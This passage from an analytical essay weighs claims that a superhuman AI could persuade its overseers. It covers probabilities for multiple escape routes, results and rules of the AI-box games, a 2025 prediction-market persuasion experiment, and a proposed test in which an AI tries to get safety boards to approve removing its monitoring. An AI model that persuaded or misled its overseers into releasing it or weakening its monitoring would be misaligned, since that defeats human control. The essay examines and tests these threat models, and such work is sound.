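or about 12 per cent. With ten independent routes of this kind, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.123)¹⁰ ≈ 0.73.

Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore admit that any particular story is unlikely and still expect its ending.

But suppose the 30 per cent expresses a doubt about whether any AI could be that persuasive, and all ten routes need it to be. If no AI can, all ten fail together. If one can, each route has a 41 per cent chance, and at least one of the ten will almost certainly work. The total is

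0.3 × (1 − 0.59¹⁰) ≈ 0.298,

which is just under 30 per cent. Ninety more routes would add almost nothing, because no number of routes can lift the total above the chance of the premise they share.

Real routes probably fall somewhere in between. The table adds two intermediate cases.

| How the ten routes depend on persuasion | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| Each has its own persuasion step, independent of the others | 73% |
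| All ten need the same 30% premise | 30% |
| There is a 50% chance that an AI can have the ability, and a 60% chance that each target gives in if it does | 47% |
| Eight need the same 30% premise; two replace persuasion with theft, which has its own 30% chance each time | 46% |

In the last case, replacing two of the persuasion routes with two that don't need persuasion raises the total by 16 points. A writer who wants to show that many routes exist should therefore look for ones that would still work if the AI were only mediocre at persuasion.

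The substitution test helps a reader decide which row fits a scenario. The reader crosses out every route that needs a better persuader than a very good human and sees what is left. Most of Sable's known methods remain, although they all assume something else, that nobody will discover them. *AI 2027* also remains largely intact, but Alex Kastner's chosen ending doesn't.

If nothing is left, the number of routes doesn't answer a doubt about persuasion, and the answer has to come from the book's arguments. It would have to be in the sixth chapter, which, by S.K.'s summary, explains why an AI would win a confrontation with humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares invite unpersuaded readers to write their own detailed story, and predict that an optimistic one will make the AI too easy to align or too powerless. A reader could accept the invitation and write about an AI that is as capable as Sable in every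 way except persuasion, and whose overseers say no to it. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably call that AI too powerless. The two stories would then contradict each other on whether the AI could persuade its overseers, which is the point in dispute, and a third story wouldn't settle it.

### The AI-box game

Yudkowsky once tried something closer to an experiment, the AI-box game. One person plays an AI confined to a computer, and another plays the gatekeeper, who can release it. They type to each other in private for at least two hours. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but can refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, and may step out of character. The AI's player can say anything but can't offer real money or make real threats, and doesn't win if the gatekeeper releases the AI by mistake. The gatekeeper decides alone, without consulting anyone. Afterwards, neither player reveals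 anything except the result unless both agree.

Yudkowsky wrote most of these rules after playing two games in 2002 with only secrecy and the minimum time agreed in advance. He played them to answer people who said they couldn't imagine anything that even a vastly superior AI could say to make them release it. Both gatekeepers let him out. *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* describes three more games, which he played after people began offering him thousands of dollars. He won one and lost two, then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose.

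Another player, who uses the name Tuxedage, later played at least six games and reported three wins and three losses. One win was as the gatekeeper, so the record as the AI is two wins and three losses. Tuxedage's rules were stricter for the gatekeeper, who had to read and consider the AI's arguments and couldn't browse other websites during the game.

| AI's player | Gatekeeper | Stakes | Released? |
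|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | $10 to the gatekeeper for holding out | Yes |
| Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | $20 to the gatekeeper for holding out | Yes |
| Yudkowsky | Three unnamed people | Thousands of dollars | Yes, no, no |
| Tuxedage | Leotal | Not given | No |
| Tuxedage | SoundLogic | $20 to play, $40 more for a release | Yes |
| Tuxedage | Alexei | $300 to play, $750 for a release | No |
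| Tuxedage | Anonymous | $300 to play, $750 for a release | No |
| Tuxedage | Anonymous | Not given | Yes |

The AI's player won five of these ten games, but that isn't a success rate for the game in general. SoundLogic had won every earlier game as a gatekeeper, so other people had played the AI and lost, and some people who lose may never report it.

The stakes may have mattered. All three gatekeepers who risked $40 or less released the AI, compared with one of the five who risked hundreds or thousands. If the stakes made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur about one time in fourteen. One gatekeeper who released Yudkowsky later wrote that the motive had been curiosity about his methods, not money, and guessed that Yudkowsky couldn't beat anyone with a serious outside reason to win. Other differences could also explain the split, such as the rule change in Alexei's game that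 let the gatekeeper decide the facts of the imagined world. But someone guarding a real AI would have far more to lose than $5,000.

The players were also poor judges of their chances. Alexei gave Tuxedage a 2 per cent chance of winning and the first anonymous gatekeeper gave less than 1 per cent, while Tuxedage estimated 90 and 85 per cent respectively. Tuxedage lost both games. If Tuxedage's estimates were right and the games were independent, the chance of that was only about 1.5 per cent, though the 90 per cent estimate came before the rule change. Although Alexei won, Alexei reported coming close to losing and concluded that being unable to think of a persuasive argument is a terrible way to estimate whether one exists.

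#### What the secrecy hides

Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret so that nobody could read one and say "Oh, I wouldn't have been convinced by that." He has a point, because a reader's reaction is weak evidence of how the argument would have worked on its target. But the secrecy leaves the persuasion step at grade 1, because the reader learns that a gatekeeper gave in and has to take the rest on trust.

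Because the records are secret, even careful outside critics can't tell whether the gatekeeper gave in to something that would also move a person guarding a dangerous machine, or to something that works only in a game. Leotal and Alexei each read the record of one of Tuxedage's later games and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. This is useful evidence against fraud, as are the defeats, since two people faking results would have had little reason to fake losses with so much money at stake. But this evidence doesn't show why the winning argument worked.

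The programmer Hal Finney suggested a partial remedy. Before the game, outsiders would question the gatekeeper and offer reasons to keep the AI confined, and the organisers would publish the conversation. Readers would then know how firmly the gatekeeper had believed in refusing, even if they never saw what changed the gatekeeper's mind.

Even if everything were published, the AI-box game would still be a one-sided test of superpersuasion. If a human can talk his way out, a superhuman AI presumably can too. But if he fails, a believer can say that he wasn't superhuman, so Tuxedage's three defeats barely weaken the claim about superintelligence. The game is a better test of the people it was designed for, who say that no words could ever persuade them, because being persuaded proves them wrong.

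Yudkowsky calls the results of his AI-box experiments "strictly anecdotal evidence". One sceptic adds that prisoners have a much stronger reason to talk their way out than any player had, and they rarely manage it. A real AI could now play the AI's role. If it lost, that would at least count against claims about that model, and nobody would need to keep its methods secret to spare a human player embarrassment. The organisers could also use a committee of gatekeepers, which would be much closer to the boards in most scenarios. Yudkowsky listed this variant but had no time to try it.

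### One man's prediction market

The Manifold experiment of 2025 avoided most of the secrecy, since much of the persuasion took place in comments that anyone could read. The site's users talked its newsletter writer into settling a market as "yes", and a couple of hundred people traded in it. Yudkowsky had suggested the idea, with an AI as the persuader, when the site's social media account asked him how to measure superhuman persuasion. The writer used humans instead, to get a benchmark.

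Partway through the month, the writer conceded that $10,000 in charitable donations that wouldn't otherwise have been made would certainly be enough to persuade him. He gave in for about $4,000, and thought the charities might have received roughly half of that anyway. Money wasn't the only influence. The most persuasive trader sent him messages every day, many of them written with AI, met him in person, and turned out to have a side bet with his own son. The writer felt somewhat guilty about giving in.

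Readers raised many objections. One thought the writer's price was very low and said that if anybody with $4,000 can buy the result, it is little evidence about superhuman persuasion. The same reader noted that another person might have held out and drawn the opposite lesson. The writer also controlled how hard he resisted. He admitted that he could have switched off his notifications and settled the market as "no", but he hadn't wanted to be completely unpersuadable because that would have made the experiment pointless. He had concluded that persuasion tends to provoke opposition. The reader replied that peer pressure has the opposite effect, since the more people urge someone to drink, the more others join in.

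These are serious faults, but readers could find them because they knew what the traders had offered. Readers can't criticise Yudkowsky's victories in the same detail.

The writer defended the experiment as a source of ideas and suggested a follow-up. If an AI could get the same concession from him with $30 of computing time and "a cute piece of string mailed to my door", that would be some evidence of superhuman persuasion. This test is better than the original because it keeps the target and the result the same and compares the cost. It would need a different person, though, because he is already known to be persuadable.

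### Turning an assertion into a checkable claim

Forecasters outside the scenario genre already write claims that other people can check. In a list of AI predictions, Ren puts a 60 per cent chance on AIs meaningfully outperforming most trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events by the end of November 2026. Ren specifies that the humans must work without AI help and describes what would settle the question, such as a better accuracy score than well-regarded forecasting platforms on a representative set of questions.

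A persuasion claim needs six details: the target, the starting belief, the change, the means, the time allowed and the date. Suppose a scenario contains this sentence:

> By the end of 2028 the AI can talk any safety board out of its objections.

The table shows one way to fill in the details.

| Detail | What the writer has to decide | One possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Who has to change their mind? | Boards of five people, each with at least ten years' experience in aviation, nuclear or drug safety |
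| Starting belief | What do they think beforehand, and how firmly? | They have read a request to remove some of an AI's monitoring, which independent engineers judge unsafe, and at least four of the five have privately voted to refuse |
| Change | What counts as success? | A majority approves the request and still approves it a week later, although each member loses a £2,000 bonus for approving an unsafe one |
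| Means | What may the AI use? | Messages and documents, including misleading ones, but no money, threats or hacking; the board can consult an engineer whom the AI cannot contact |
| Time | How long does it have? | Two weeks |
| Date | When must this be possible? | By 31 December 2028, with an AI that is available to the public |

The claim still needs a comparison, because superpersuasion means doing clearly better than the best humans. The organisers could assign 120 boards at random. Forty would deal with the AI, forty with the best human advocates available, and forty with nobody, to show how many boards change their minds without any persuasion. The writer can then replace the original sentence, or add a note to it:

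> By 31 December 2028, a publicly available AI will use only messages and documents to get at least 20 of 40 experienced safety boards to approve, within two weeks, an unsafe request that they had been ready to refuse. The best human advocates will manage this with no more than 10 of another 40 boards. The probability that both predictions come true is about 30 per cent.

The new version is weaker than the old one. It replaces "any safety board" with half of them, because nobody can test every board. A writer who objects to this change has to say how many refusals the original claim would have allowed. If it allowed none, one board's refusal would refute it.

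Several results would count against the new claim:

- The AI wins over fewer than 20 boards.
- The human advocates do about as well as the AI. A gap of ten boards would be hard to put down to chance, but a gap of three wouldn't.
- The boards that nobody tries to persuade change their minds almost as often.
- Many boards approve the request and then reverse their decision within the week.

If the organisers ran a smaller version every year and each new model did no better than the last, the writer should lower the 30 per cent before the 2028 deadline. A success by other means, such as bribing a board member, wouldn't support the claim, although it might support a different scenario.

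The full test would be expensive, since it would need 600 experienced people for two weeks, and its boards would know that no real AI was going to escape. Failing it would not prove that superpersuasion is impossible. But even if nobody runs the test, writing the claim down makes clear what the writer meant and lets a critic dispute the choice of engineers or offer a bet. Bets about AI catastrophe are awkward, because someone who expects a catastrophe has no use for winnings that arrive after it. Two commenters on the essay by Barnett and colleagues tried to solve this by having the optimist pay first and the pessimist repay the money with interest years later. A bet on the safety boards would not need this arrangement, since both sides would expect to be alive when it was settled.

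The result would also affect the argument from many routes. Suppose the writer gives a 30 per cent chance that an AI can be persuasive enough, which is the premise all ten routes share, and expects the boards to behave as predicted 70 per cent of the time if the premise is true and 10 per cent of the time if it is false. The probability of the predicted result is then 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28, which the claim gives as "about 30 per cent". If the prediction comes true, the probability of the premise rises to 0.21/0.28, or 75 per cent. If it fails, the probability falls to 0.09/0.72, or 12.5 per cent. The chance that at least one of the ten routes works can't then be higher than 12.5 per cent, because they all depend on the premise.
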